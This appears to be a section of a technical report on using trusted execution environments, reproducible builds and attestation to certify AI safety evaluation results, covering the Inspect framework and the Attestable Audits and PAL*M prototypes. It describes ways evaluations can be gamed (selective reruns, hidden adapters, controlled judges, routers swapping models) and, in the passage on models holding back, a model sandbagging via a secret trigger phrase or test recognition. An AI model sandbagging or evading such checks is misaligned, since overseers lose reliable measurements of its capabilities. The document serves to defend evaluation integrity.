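Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the records can be read in random order. But the product changes if the operator alters, drops, repeats or moves a record. An evaluator with millions of items could use this method, but it would be unnecessary for 2,000.

### Things missing from the list

A model's behaviour depends on more than its main weights file. Developers often adjust a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights applied on top of the original ones. A 50 MB adapter might be enough to make a 1 TB model refuse every question about viruses. If the loader hashed only the main file, the verifier would see the committed model's hash beside a score obtained with the adapter. An extra line in the system prompt could have the same effect, as could inference code that replaced certain answers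 before they were scored.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) deals with this by including the adapter in the model's hash and binding the system prompt, inputs and output in another attestation. PAL\*M's definition of an evaluation has no separate entry for settings such as the system prompt, so a verifier would have to find them in the measured software or ask for an extra entry.

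It is difficult to think of every relevant file in advance, so it is safer for the loader to refuse anything not on the agreed list. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), an architecture for clusters of protected machines, applies this rule to programs. Each machine rejects any software package whose hash is missing from a signed list of permitted ones. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a kernel module that hashes the running AI application and obtains its decryption keys only if the hash is acceptable. The launch measurement covers this module, so an operator cannot replace it undetected.

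Even a complete list does not protect against bugs. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a flaw in a program inside a TEE just as they could outside it. Some evaluation harnesses are exposed to this because they run code that the model has written. If that code could reach the loader's memory, it could change the list before the processor signed it. Schnabl and colleagues therefore run the audit code and the model in a sandbox, a restricted area within the protected machine, so that neither can interfere with the measurements.

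### Reports from two different machines

Checking both chips through one service does not by itself link their reports. Intel's combined attestation service collects the two kinds of evidence independently, and the GPU can be in a local or a remote server, according to the service's documentation. The attested GPU might therefore not be the one that produced the answers.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers, includes an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". For an evaluation, a verifier should accept only "true" and ask how the service established it.

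One way to link the GPU's report to the CPU's is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of computers owned by anonymous strangers, in which each CVM places its GPUs' reports in the data field of its TDX quote. The network repeats the check with a fresh challenge about every 72 minutes.

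Nesting proves that the CVM received the GPU's report, but the report could have come over a network from a GPU in another machine. The encrypted session between the two chips links the CVM to the GPU itself. In PAL\*M, the CVM and GPU agree on session keys before any work begins, and the CVM's attestation covers this step. If the measured driver sends weights only through that session, only the GPU with the matching keys can read them. Relay attacks exploit systems that lack this link or a similar one between the quote and the physical machine.

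The draft's assumptions also cause problems for the worked example. Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays fixed after set-up, so attaching another GPU would invalidate the result. The loader could enforce this by requesting the GPU reports again at the end and comparing the chips' identifiers. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVIDIA's NVLink, but a model spread across eight GPUs usually needs those connections to pass intermediate results between GPUs. A result in this format would not cover such a run unless the standard or the set-up changed.

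### Answers that vary from run to run

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Schnabl and colleagues ran one compressed model in three set-ups on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the differences to random sampling.

Even with the randomness turned off, a model can give different answers to the same question. GPUs round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order may depend on how many questions the GPU is processing at once. Occasionally that small difference changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

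*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that when a model's output can vary, the signature shows that a particular output came with a particular attested state, but does not rule out other outputs. A sceptic who later obtained the model and got 15% would not have disproved a certified result of 14%.

An evaluation can limit the effect of randomness by fixing the number of attempts per question and reporting the spread of scores. The settings should include the random seed, which determines the sequence of random choices. Better still, the loader could derive the seed from the verifier's challenge, which would prevent the developer from trying many seeds in private and proposing the one with the lowest score.

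### Judges, tools and web pages outside the machine

The example uses short answers that a program can compare with an answer key. Many safety evaluations are less self-contained. A second AI model may grade long answers, and tests of hacking skills may give the model a target network or access to the web. Anything from outside the CVM can affect the score without appearing in the measurements.

If the harness sends each answer to a judge model run by another company, the certificate can show which verdicts the harness received, but not which model gave them or what instructions it was given. A developer who controlled the judge could lower the score without changing anything on the list. Human judges, like the AVERI staff in the Gemini trial, can also be outside the boundary, and no processor can attest their judgement.

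The most direct fix is to load the judge's weights into the same machine and add their hash to the list, although this takes more GPU memory. Alternatively, the judge can run on a second attested machine, with its own quote tied to the first machine's. An evaluator can replace the live web with a saved copy of the relevant pages and hash it as part of the dataset. Where these options are impractical, the harness can at least record and hash everything it receives from outside. An auditor could then check the record for manipulated replies, but the hardware would not have prevented them.

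### The only run, or the best of ten

If every repair works, the hardware is sound and all eight checks succeed, the verifier knows that this harness ran on this model and produced 14%, but not how many other runs there were.

Random variation alone lets a developer report a somewhat lower score by repeating the test and choosing the lowest result. If each of the 2,000 questions had an independent 14% chance of being answered correctly on every run, the lowest of ten runs would typically score about 12.8%. With only 50 questions, it would be about 7%, half the true figure. Changing the system prompt or settings between runs could move the score further, and each run would still produce a valid certificate.

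Registering runs beforehand is a partial remedy. The developer and evaluator publish the hashes of the model, test and settings, together with the number of runs and the date. A registered run with no published result then looks suspicious. This works only if the developer cannot also run the test unregistered.

Preventing that requires a record of every start, which is possible if each start needs a key. In Patidar and colleagues' network, a service called a key broker holds the key to each machine's encrypted disk and releases it only after a successful attestation. Confidential AI uses a similar broker, which releases a key only to an approved program started with approved options. The broker receives every request, so even a run that the operator stopped early would leave a record.

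Locking the test questions is a better defence against selective reporting than locking only the weights, which would do little because the developer already has them and can run them wherever it likes. If the evaluator's broker holds the only key to the questions, the developer cannot run the test without the evaluator knowing. The approved harness must also run the test only the agreed number of times for each release of the key, and delete the questions afterwards. Schambach and colleagues' design also limits a CVM to one instance, so that an operator cannot start two copies on a single approval.

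These measures don't stop a developer from rehearsing public questions on another machine. Even if the questions are secret, the developer can write similar ones, test ten versions of its model on them, and commit only the version with the most favourable results. That would be legitimate if the developer released that version, so the value of the result also depends on which model people end up using.

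### A poor test, or a model that holds back

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* states that attestation proves nothing about the quality of a model or the validity of a scoring scheme. If the scheme is flawed, attestation proves only that the software applied it consistently. The same is true of a safety test. If 300 of the 2,000 answers in the key are wrong, the hash identifies the key but does not reveal the errors. If short questions are a poor guide to whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory, certifying a score of 14% does not make it a better guide.

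Attestation makes a secret test easier to review. The evaluator can show the questions to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement, and the expert can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. A match confirms that the expert is reviewing the test the model took, rather than a better version prepared for the review.

A model might also underperform on purpose. Its developer could have trained it to answer dangerous questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, or the model might recognise a test and underperform even if nobody intended it to. Schnabl and colleagues mention intentional underperformance among the ways audits can fail to serve the public, but their protocol does not detect it, because the weights still have the right hash, the answers still come from the model, and the low score accurately reflects those answers.

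Fixing the weights helps investigators somewhat, because the developer cannot change the model between tests. An evaluator who suspects underperformance could ask for the committed model to be trained a little on similar questions and then retested. If the score jumped from 14% to 60%, the knowledge was probably already in the model. PAL\*M can attest fine-tuning as well as evaluation, and a verifier can chain the two attestations to confirm that the retrained model came from the committed one. A low score after retraining would be only moderately reassuring, since the training might have been too weak to overcome a well-hidden behaviour.

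### The tested model and the one in use

A certificate from Friday's test does not show which model customers are using the following week. The developer might release a different version by mistake, or update the model a month later without repeating the test.

A developer can show that users are getting the audited model by serving it from an attested machine that checks its hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the serving machine first fetches the audit's attestation from the public log. When the developer loads a model, the machine hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Each reply then comes with a new attestation linking the model, the user's prompt, the reply and the audit result. A user who received dangerous instructions from a supposedly safe model could show this attestation to a regulator.

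Tinfoil already offers part of this commercially. Its users can calculate a public model's root hash themselves and compare it with the one in a machine's attestation. For a private model, whose weights they can't see, they can still check that the hash stays the same from day to day. If an evaluation certificate carried the same root hash, they could also see how that model scored.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes extending the comparison back to training. A TEE would confirm that the weights have the same hash when training ends, during evaluation and in deployment. The paper estimates that this will be feasible in one to four years and calls the technology very close to ready for production. It leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough or the method needs new ones.

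Developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes its hash. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the protected machine compresses the model itself and attests that the small version came from the large one. They suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and cite the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. However, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap of that size could put the audited version below a safety threshold and the deployed version above it, so it would be safer to test the version that people will use.

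A product may also add a system prompt, filters, web search or a customer's own fine-tuning, any of which can make the model more or less dangerous than it was in the test. The serving machine can hash these as well, and a strict verifier would require them to match the tested settings. Products change often, so the evaluator would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Attested serving also covers only the machines that take part. A user who checks the hash learns which model answered their questions. The developer could still run a different model for other customers, or use a more capable one internally that nobody outside has tested, without affecting the public model's certificate.

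## Whether outsiders can rebuild the evaluation software and get the same hash

A matching hash shows only that the approved harness ran. To find out how that harness scores answers, somebody has to connect the hash to readable source code. Otherwise the developer could publish one harness, compile a doctored version and supply that version's hash as the reference value, and every check would pass.

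A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether the attested program came from the published source. The harness's maintainers publish the source with complete build instructions, including the exact compiler, libraries and commands. An outsider follows the instructions on their own computer, hashes the output and compares it with the reference value. If the hashes match, the attested program came from that source, whoever compiled it. If they differ, the cause could be a harmless timestamp or a doctored scoring function, and the outsider can't tell which from the hashes alone.

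### Why the same source gives different hashes

Most hash mismatches have ordinary causes. Build tools write the current time into their output, list files in whatever order the disk returns them, and record the name of the build folder. If a build recipe lists a package without a version, the build uses whichever version is newest that day. A newer compiler may translate the same source into different instructions.

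*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives the example of a three-line recipe for a container image, which starts from a standard Python image, installs two packages and copies in one file. Two builds gave different hashes, beginning 44c6fb81 and e391a774. A revised recipe identified the starting image by its hash, specified version 3.0.0 of the Flask package, and set a fixed date for the build tools. Two builds of this recipe gave the same hash, beginning 50d70b92.

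Many build tools follow a convention called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives them a fixed date to use instead of the clock. Lock files keep package versions the same across builds by listing the exact version of every package, usually with its hash. If two builds still differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both and shows where, so an investigator can tell a changed date from a changed scoring rule.

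Comparing hashes won't expose a doctored compiler if both people use it, because they will get the same doctored program. A cautious verifier would therefore want to be able to rebuild the compiler as well.

### How often rebuilding succeeds

Solarin tested container recipes from 2,000 GitHub projects, of which 1,123 produced an image. Only 30 of those (2.7%) gave the same hash twice without changes. Fixing the timestamps in the build tools made another 209 (18.6%) match. The other 884 still differed, often because of leftover logs and caches. The test was fairly easy because both builds ran on the same kind of machine. An outsider rebuilding months later may find that packages have changed or disappeared. According to a literature review, *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026), such outside changes are the most commonly documented cause of failure.

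Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four public registries without their authors' help, including 9,000 from PyPI, the main registry for Python. They completed rebuilds for 49.1% of the PyPI packages with no provenance statement, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched the published file, so about 32% of these packages were successfully matched. They counted a match even if the files differed in timestamps or documentation, and they left out packages with no link to public source code, so the rate of exact matches across PyPI must be lower. Python packages containing compiled code, which machine-learning software depends on heavily, did far worse than the rest.

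But the main problem was that the researchers often lacked the package author's build recipe. When they built each package twice with their own recipe, 93% to 100% of the pairs were identical, depending on the experiment. In one case the author had used version 3.2.3 of the Cython compiler and the rebuild used 3.2.6, because the source did not specify a version. The parties to an evaluation can write everything down before they build, so they should do much better than 32%. *AROMA+* (2026) summarises an earlier study of six package ecosystems by Benedetti and colleagues, which found that nearly all packages could become reproducible with modest changes to configuration and tools.

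High rates of reproducibility are possible with Nix, a package manager whose recipes specify every input. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that the share of reproducible Python packages in Nix's collection rose from 27.64% in December 2017 to 98.28% in April 2023. Haskell packages stayed at around 60%. But a confidential virtual machine's disk image has a single hash, so every package in it must match. If an image contained 40 packages, each with an independent 98.28% chance of matching, all 40 would match only about half the time.

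If the published package and the rebuilt one differ only in a date, their hashes won't match, but a reviewer can still approve the published file's hash as the reference value, though this takes time. Solarin and colleagues spent 30 to 60 minutes on each mismatch they diagnosed by hand.

### What a signed build record adds

If nobody has rebuilt a program, a provenance statement is the next best evidence. It is a signed record of the source, tools and builder that produced the program. Three projects supply most of the machinery:

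- in-toto defines a standard format, in which a statement identifies a file by its hash and then makes a claim about it, such as which source it came from.
- Sigstore lets a person or an automated build sign under an identity, such as a GitHub account, without keeping a long-term key. It also records signatures in a public log.
- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust the record. At build level 1 a record exists. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own scripts.

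PyPI (2024) accepts such records and calls them attestations, although no special hardware signs them. It prefers identities to conventional keys because keys get lost or stolen. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that projects now produce the records by default if they use PyPI's official publishing workflow with Trusted Publishing, which ties each release to an automated build. When Willison, a software developer, released a package this way, PyPI displayed the repository and the workflow file that had published it. But Solarin and colleagues found build records for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

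A signed record moves trust from the person who uploaded the file to the service that built it. An intruder who controls the service can make it sign a doctored harness. An independent rebuild would expose the tampering, because a clean computer would produce a different hash. Evaluators should also consider who owns the service. Many open-source projects build on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, a company that also develops AI models.

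A record also doesn't make rebuilding much easier. PyPI packages with records were far easier to verify than those without, but Solarin and colleagues attribute only 3.6 percentage points of the difference to the information in the records, and the rest to the better habits of the projects that publish them. Some records point to the wrong version of the source because the release process edits the code after the version is recorded.

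Another option is to run the compiler inside a TEE, so that the hardware signs the build record. The verifier would then not need to trust the build service, only the chip maker, which it has to trust anyway. Asad and colleagues mention such a system, Kettle, but leave its description to a later paper.

For model weights, outsiders can expect a signature at most, because repeating a frontier training run would be very expensive and small differences in GPU arithmetic would probably change the hash anyway. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes with Sigstore or an ordinary key. In an evaluation, the signature would stop a developer from later denying that it had committed to a particular hash, but it does not show what data or methods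 produced the weights.

### Inspect, layer by layer

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. The institute has helped the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research adopt its tools for isolating tests. A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. A London non-profit maintains the library, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

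An attested evaluation would put Inspect in a CVM with everything it needs. Outsiders could reproduce the hash of the whole image without compiling every part if the build recipe fetched prebuilt files and checked each one's hash. They would then know exactly which files ran, but would still need other evidence about how the prebuilt files were made.

| Layer | Best evidence for outsiders | Main obstacle |
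|---|---|---|
| Firmware and kernel of the CVM | Rebuild | A cloud provider may supply closed firmware, leaving only its signature |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Rebuild | The firmware it loads onto the GPU is closed |
| CUDA libraries | NVIDIA's signature, with a pinned hash | NVIDIA does not publish the source |
| Inference engine, such as vLLM | Pinned hash; rebuilding is possible in principle | Compiled GPU code that needs NVIDIA's closed compiler |
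| Inspect itself | Pinned hash; rebuilding is possible in principle | The package includes ready-compiled programs |
| Other Python packages | Pinned hashes; rebuild where possible | Inspect accepts a range of versions |
| Test code and scoring rules | Read the source and hash it | Few, since Python code needs no compiling |
| Public test items | Pinned hash | Some tests may download the latest version |
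| Secret test items | Hash, with a reviewer's signature | Outsiders cannot read them |
| Sandbox images | Pinned hash | The default name can point to a new image |
| Judge model with open weights | Pinned hash and publisher's signature | Nobody can practically repeat the training |
| Judge model behind another company's interface | That company's word | No weights to hash |

A developer cannot alter the closed CUDA libraries without changing the hash. The remaining risk is a flaw or back door from NVIDIA, which the verifier already depends on for the GPU. The inference engine is a more likely place to hide something, because developers often modify their engines for speed. An evaluator should insist on inspecting the source of a modified engine or on using a standard public version.

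The origin of Inspect's own package is poorly documented. The UK AI Security Institute uploaded version 0.3.229 in May 2026 without Trusted Publishing, and PyPI's page for the release lists the files' hashes but shows no build record. Anyone can therefore check that they have the same file as everyone else, but to check that it matches the source code, they have to rebuild the package.

The rebuild is complicated by small compiled programs that Inspect places in its sandboxes, the isolated containers where a model can run commands. The ordinary package includes these programs, but a version installed from the source package downloads them at first use, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide. In an attested run, the download would bring in unmeasured software, so the loader should refuse it. A rule recorded in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* in October 2026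 requires a new version number for any change to what goes into building these programs, which should help outsiders match them to their source.

The other Python packages are easier to pin. The listing for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows 41 direct dependencies, none pinned to an exact version, so two people who install the same release a week apart may get different software. Inspect's repository has a lock file for its developers, and evaluators could use that file or create their own.

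Sandbox images also need to be pinned by hash. Unless a test specifies otherwise, Inspect uses an official Python image labelled "python:3.12-bookworm", and the publisher can move that label to a newer image at any time. The UK AI Security Institute suggests pinning to control when updates arrive. Rebuilding the image to get the same hash would be harder. When Solarin rebuilt an official Go programming language image from the image's own recipe, two of the five layers differed in size, by nine and two bytes.

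Some settings are in neither the code nor the image. In its standard sandboxes, Inspect keeps only the last 10 MB of a command's output and discards the rest without an error. An environment variable can change that limit, and an operator who set it very low might cut off the evidence that a model had succeeded. The list of hashes should therefore cover environment variables too.

Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends pinning each dataset of test items to an exact version. However, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* states that the project no longer enforces these standards, so a verifier has to check each test. The best-practice guide also tells test writers to let users substitute another judge model, which is convenient for research, but a certificate has to identify the judge actually used. Even the default judge can be uncertain. For example, Inspect Evals'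 *Versioning and Changelog Policy* describes a fix to how one test, StrongREJECT, chose its judge.

### Vouching for test items that outsiders cannot read

A hash commits an evaluator to a secret dataset but does not show that the questions are any good. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and dataset, and the auditor shows them to nobody else. The regulator could sign a statement, perhaps in the in-toto format, that it had read the dataset with this hash and found it suitable. The public would have to trust the regulator's honesty and competence, as would the developer, which cannot check whether the questions are fair. Signatures from two or three reviewers with different interests would be more convincing.

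Random sampling would reduce the need to trust the evaluator. Before the run, the evaluator adds a long random number to each of 2,000 items, so that nobody can confirm a guessed question by hashing it, then hashes each item separately and publishes the hashes. After the run, a public lottery picks 60 items, and the evaluator reveals them with their random numbers. If 5% of the items were faulty, the sample would have only about a 4% chance of missing them all. The evaluator can't use those 60 questions again. Once the test is out of date, the evaluator can publish the remaining items, and anyone can check them against the original hashes.

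In Inspect, a test item can include files, a set-up script and its own sandbox configuration, so a developer who agrees to run a secret dataset may also be agreeing to run hidden programs. Inspect's default configuration cuts the sandbox off from the internet, but a custom one replaces it completely, and Docker, the container software, then allows outgoing connections unless configured to block them. A malicious item could use such a connection to send out whatever the model wrote in the sandbox. For short-answer tests, the public harness could reject hidden items that contain anything except questions and answer keys. If a test needs scripts, the developer would want the CVM itself to block outside connections.

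### Who approves the next version

The UK AI Security Institute published 93 releases of Inspect between 3 January and 26 September 2026, about one every three days, and 11 more in October. Each has a new hash, and some change scores. One October release fixed two scoring functions that awarded full marks when the expected answer was effectively blank. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and its notes include a warning that results may shift. The notes for version 0.3.279 contain only "Internal improvements", so anyone approving that release would have had to read the changed code.

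Staying on an old version is not safe either. Until another October release, Inspect used the host machine to unpack archives that the tested model could have tampered with. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* found the same conflict in research on containers, where some authors recommend pinning everything and others prefer labels that bring in security updates.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a Reference Value Provider Service, which supplies known-good measurements to the verifier. In an evaluation, whoever can add a value to such a service decides which harness is approved. A developer with sole control could try several releases of the harness and approve the one that gave its model the lowest score on a test of dangerous knowledge. An evaluator with sole control could approve a harness that leaked the developer's weights.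 It would be safer to require signatures from both, plus one from somebody who had rebuilt the image independently.

Inspect Evals has a numbering system that would help the approvers. Its *Task Versioning* policy gives each test a number that goes up whenever a change could make results incomparable, and a letter for changes in how users run it. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a machine-learning engineering test that went from 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026. One of the changes was a longer time limit for each item.

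A test's version number covers the test but not the framework it runs on. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 works with any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards, so two runs of the same test version could use different scoring functions. The approvers would therefore need to approve the hash of the whole image and use the test's version number only as a guide to whether results are comparable.

They could freeze one image for each round of tests, perhaps for three months, and publish its hash with an expiry date. If an urgent security fix required a new image before then, they could run both images on an open model with public questions to check whether the scores differed by more than chance would explain. If somebody later found a scoring error in an approved image, they could withdraw its hash, and verifiers could identify every certificate that depended on it.

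## Laboratory prototypes that attest an evaluation

Even when everyone has approved the same image, the evaluation has to run inside a protected machine at an acceptable speed and price. University and company researchers have built prototypes that do this with small models. On a GPU, the hashing and signing added little time to a test. The prototypes still have gaps, particularly when testing an agent that uses tools.

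### An audit on ordinary processors

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built their Attestable Audits prototype without a protected GPU. They used Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that walls off some of a rented server's processor cores and memory. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** An enclave can compress the developer's full model and attest the link between the two versions.
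2. **Audit.** The developer sends the model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result with an attestation.
3. **Serve.** Users send prompts to an enclave that accepts only the audited model.

Each enclave starts by creating a pair of encryption keys and putting the public key in an attestation. The developer checks that attestation before encrypting its weights with the key, and the auditor does the same with the questions. Only the enclave that produced the attestation can decrypt what they send, so neither has to trust the other or the person who started the machine.

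The researchers set six security goals:

- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the weights and the code that runs them.
- Audit verifiability: the attestation ties the result to an approved version of the test.
- Confidentiality: the weights and test data stay secret.
- Transparency: anyone can see the hashes of the software image, model and audit, and can check the build steps.
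- Statelessness: nothing from one session remains in the machine for the next.
- Output verifiability: a user can confirm that a reply came from the audited model.

The published protocol is a sketch that leaves out details such as protection against replayed messages. Its text and pseudocode are also inconsistent, which an implementer would need to resolve. In the text, the attestation binds the model and test to the result, but the pseudocode passes only the model and test hashes to the signing function and publishes the result separately. An enclave that followed the pseudocode literally would leave the score unsigned, so the operator could change it, for example from 41% to 14%.

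AWS both operates the server and signs the attestation, so it could forge a result without a separate chip maker's help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each verifier can rely on the one it trusts. But every extra machine also holds the weights and questions, and a flaw in any machine could leak both.

### Slow answers and a misleading ratio

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarising news articles, and ToxicChat for responses to offensive or manipulative messages. They repeated the tests on two unprotected CPU set-ups and on an ordinary GPU, which ran the uncompressed model. Speeds are in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

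| Set-up | MMLU score | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 CPU cores | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 CPU cores, no enclave | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 CPU cores, no enclave | 48.6% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the price, mainly because the team had to rent a server twice as large and leave half its cores to the host.

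Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7, but that compares the four unprotected cores with the GPU. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running a language model on a CPU, so the 48-fold figure is a poor measure of the cost of attestation. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on protected GPUs might have an overhead as small as fivefold, but they did not build one.

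The enclave's low speed would rule out many safety tests. If an agent wrote a million tokens while trying to break into a practice network, the GPU would need about 1.4 hours and the enclave more than six days. The enclave is better suited to multiple-choice questions, which need only a one-letter answer.

Part of the difference in MMLU scores came from formatting. The prompt asked for only A, B, C or D, but the compressed model sometimes gave replies the scoring program could not read. Excluding those replies raises its score from 51.4% to 57.4%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, counting unreadable replies as wrong would make a model look safer than it is. The harness also skipped any prompt too long for the model's settings. An outsider cannot detect either rule from the score alone, but the attestation covers the code that implements them, so anyone who can read that code can find them.

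The other benchmarks showed no sign that the enclave distorted the results. The enclave's summaries averaged 0.47 on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to reference summaries, and those from the unprotected CPUs averaged 0.49 to 0.50. The uncompressed model on the GPU averaged 0.58. An automatic classifier judged 2.4% of the enclave's ToxicChat replies toxic, and 2.6% of the GPU's.

### Moving the evaluation onto a protected GPU

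PAL\*M, from the University of Waterloo and collaborators in Finland and Sweden, removes the main cause of the slowness by running the model on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential-computing mode, attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. For an evaluation, Chantasantitam and colleagues require hashes of the model, tokenizer, test set and score. The virtual machine combines these with the GPU's attestation, the name of the operation and a challenge, and Intel's hardware signs the whole set. PAL\*M defines similar attestations for training, fine-tuning, compression and chat sessions.

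The team tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B (15 GB) and the smaller Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. They ran all 57 subjects of MMLU with a widely used open-source harness, and scored German-to-English translations on 3,003 records. They ran each experiment five times and compared the average time with that on the same protected machine without PAL\*M's measurements. Their percentages therefore exclude the time added by confidential mode.

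With the test set in protected memory, MMLU on the Llama model took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73. PAL\*M added less than half a minute to the translation test, which took about two hours. Hashing the weights took most of the extra time. It happens once per run, so longer tests have a lower percentage overhead. Producing the signed evidence took between one and two seconds.

For the same reason, certifying a single answer adds proportionally more time than certifying a whole session. The Llama model took 43 seconds to answer one question with PAL\*M and 15 seconds without it. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with PAL\*M and 227 seconds without it. An evaluator should therefore attest a whole test at once rather than each answer separately.

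### A dataset fingerprint that ignores reading order

PAL\*M's larger overheads occur when the dataset stays on disk and the software reads records as it needs them. In this case, PAL\*M uses the fingerprint described earlier, which multiplies together the hashes of the records and their positions.

A three-record dataset shows how this works. Suppose that the records are A, B and C, and that hashing each one with its position gives 17 for A in first place, 23 for B in second and 40 for C in third. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 101:

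| What the software reads | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 × 23 × 40 = 15,640 | 86 |
| C, A, B, each with its correct position | 40 × 17 × 23 = 15,640 | 86 |
| A and C only | 17 × 40 = 680 | 74 |
| A twice, then C | 17 × 17 × 40 = 11,560 | 46 |
| B in first place and A in second, then C | 58 × 12 × 40 = 27,840 | 65 |

In the last row, A and B have new hashes, 12 and 58, because their positions have changed. With a prime as small as 101, an operator could easily find a different dataset with the fingerprint 86. PAL\*M uses a prime more than 600 digits long, which makes such a search impractical.

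The method requires the software to read every record exactly once. For an evaluation that draws 500 questions at random from a pool of 10,000, the researchers suggest using a tree of hashes instead, which can confirm individual records. The fingerprint is also complete only at the end of the test, so an altered question would not be detected until then.

Each record adds about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the task, or about five seconds for 2,000 questions. The Llama model's time on MMLU rose from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes. The overhead is proportionally much larger when the computer does little work on each record. Calculating statistics for BookCorpus, which has 74 million records, took 577 minutes instead of 332.

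Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads of less than 11% for common operations and roughly 38% to 43% for dataset work of this kind. These percentages are shares of the total running time, including the overhead, so they understate the delay. With a 42.5% overhead, the BookCorpus job took 74% longer. Two common operations also slightly exceed 11% in the detailed results: MMLU on the Llama model with the data on disk (11.24%) and the 50-question session (11.39%). Both took about 13% longer.

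A faster version of the fingerprint, based on elliptic curves, cut the measurement overhead by 47% in one test. The team tried a simple implementation whose running time varies slightly between records. This could leak information, so they recommend it only for public data.

### What a machine-checked proof can establish

PAL\*M also uses a program, the Tamarin Prover, to check its protocol for flaws. Tamarin takes an abstract description of the messages each party sends and the secrets each party holds. It searches every possible sequence of events, assuming an attacker who can read, alter, replay and invent messages. If no sequence breaks a stated rule, Tamarin has proved that the rule holds for that description.

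The attacker in this model controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machine. The team checked four versions of the protocol, with data in memory or on disk and with public or private results. In each, they proved that the signing keys stay secret and that a verifier accepts a quote only if:

- the virtual machine started from the software image named in the quote;
- Intel's signing component produced the quote, after checking that nobody had altered the underlying report;
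- the machine had loaded the stated inputs into protected memory;
- the result came from running the stated operation on those inputs.

The Tamarin proof is good evidence that the protocol links its messages correctly. For example, an operator who controls only the host software cannot combine the model hash from one run with the score from another. But the proof assumes that hashing and signing are perfect and models the evaluation as a single abstract function, so it does not rule out bugs in the harness or in PAL\*M's own Python code.

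It also assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as specified and that the GPU and virtual machine are already securely connected. The proof does not cover attackers who swap the GPU, open the server and tap its memory, or learn secrets from timing. For data on disk, the Tamarin proof assumes that equal fingerprints mean equal data, which the researchers prove by hand. A dishonest developer with access to its own servers could try several of the attacks that the proof leaves out.

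### Tampering after the hash

PAL\*M's evidence has a further limit, which follow-up work from Waterloo addresses. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing systems attest the software that a protected machine started with and the hashes that this software reports. An attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library during the run could replace the weights after the loader has hashed them, or overwrite the answers, and the quote would look the same.

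They also consider machines that hold several models and a router that chooses between them. An attacker who manipulated the router could send dangerous questions to a smaller, less capable model without changing any of the files. The list of hashes would still be accurate, but it would not show which model had answered.

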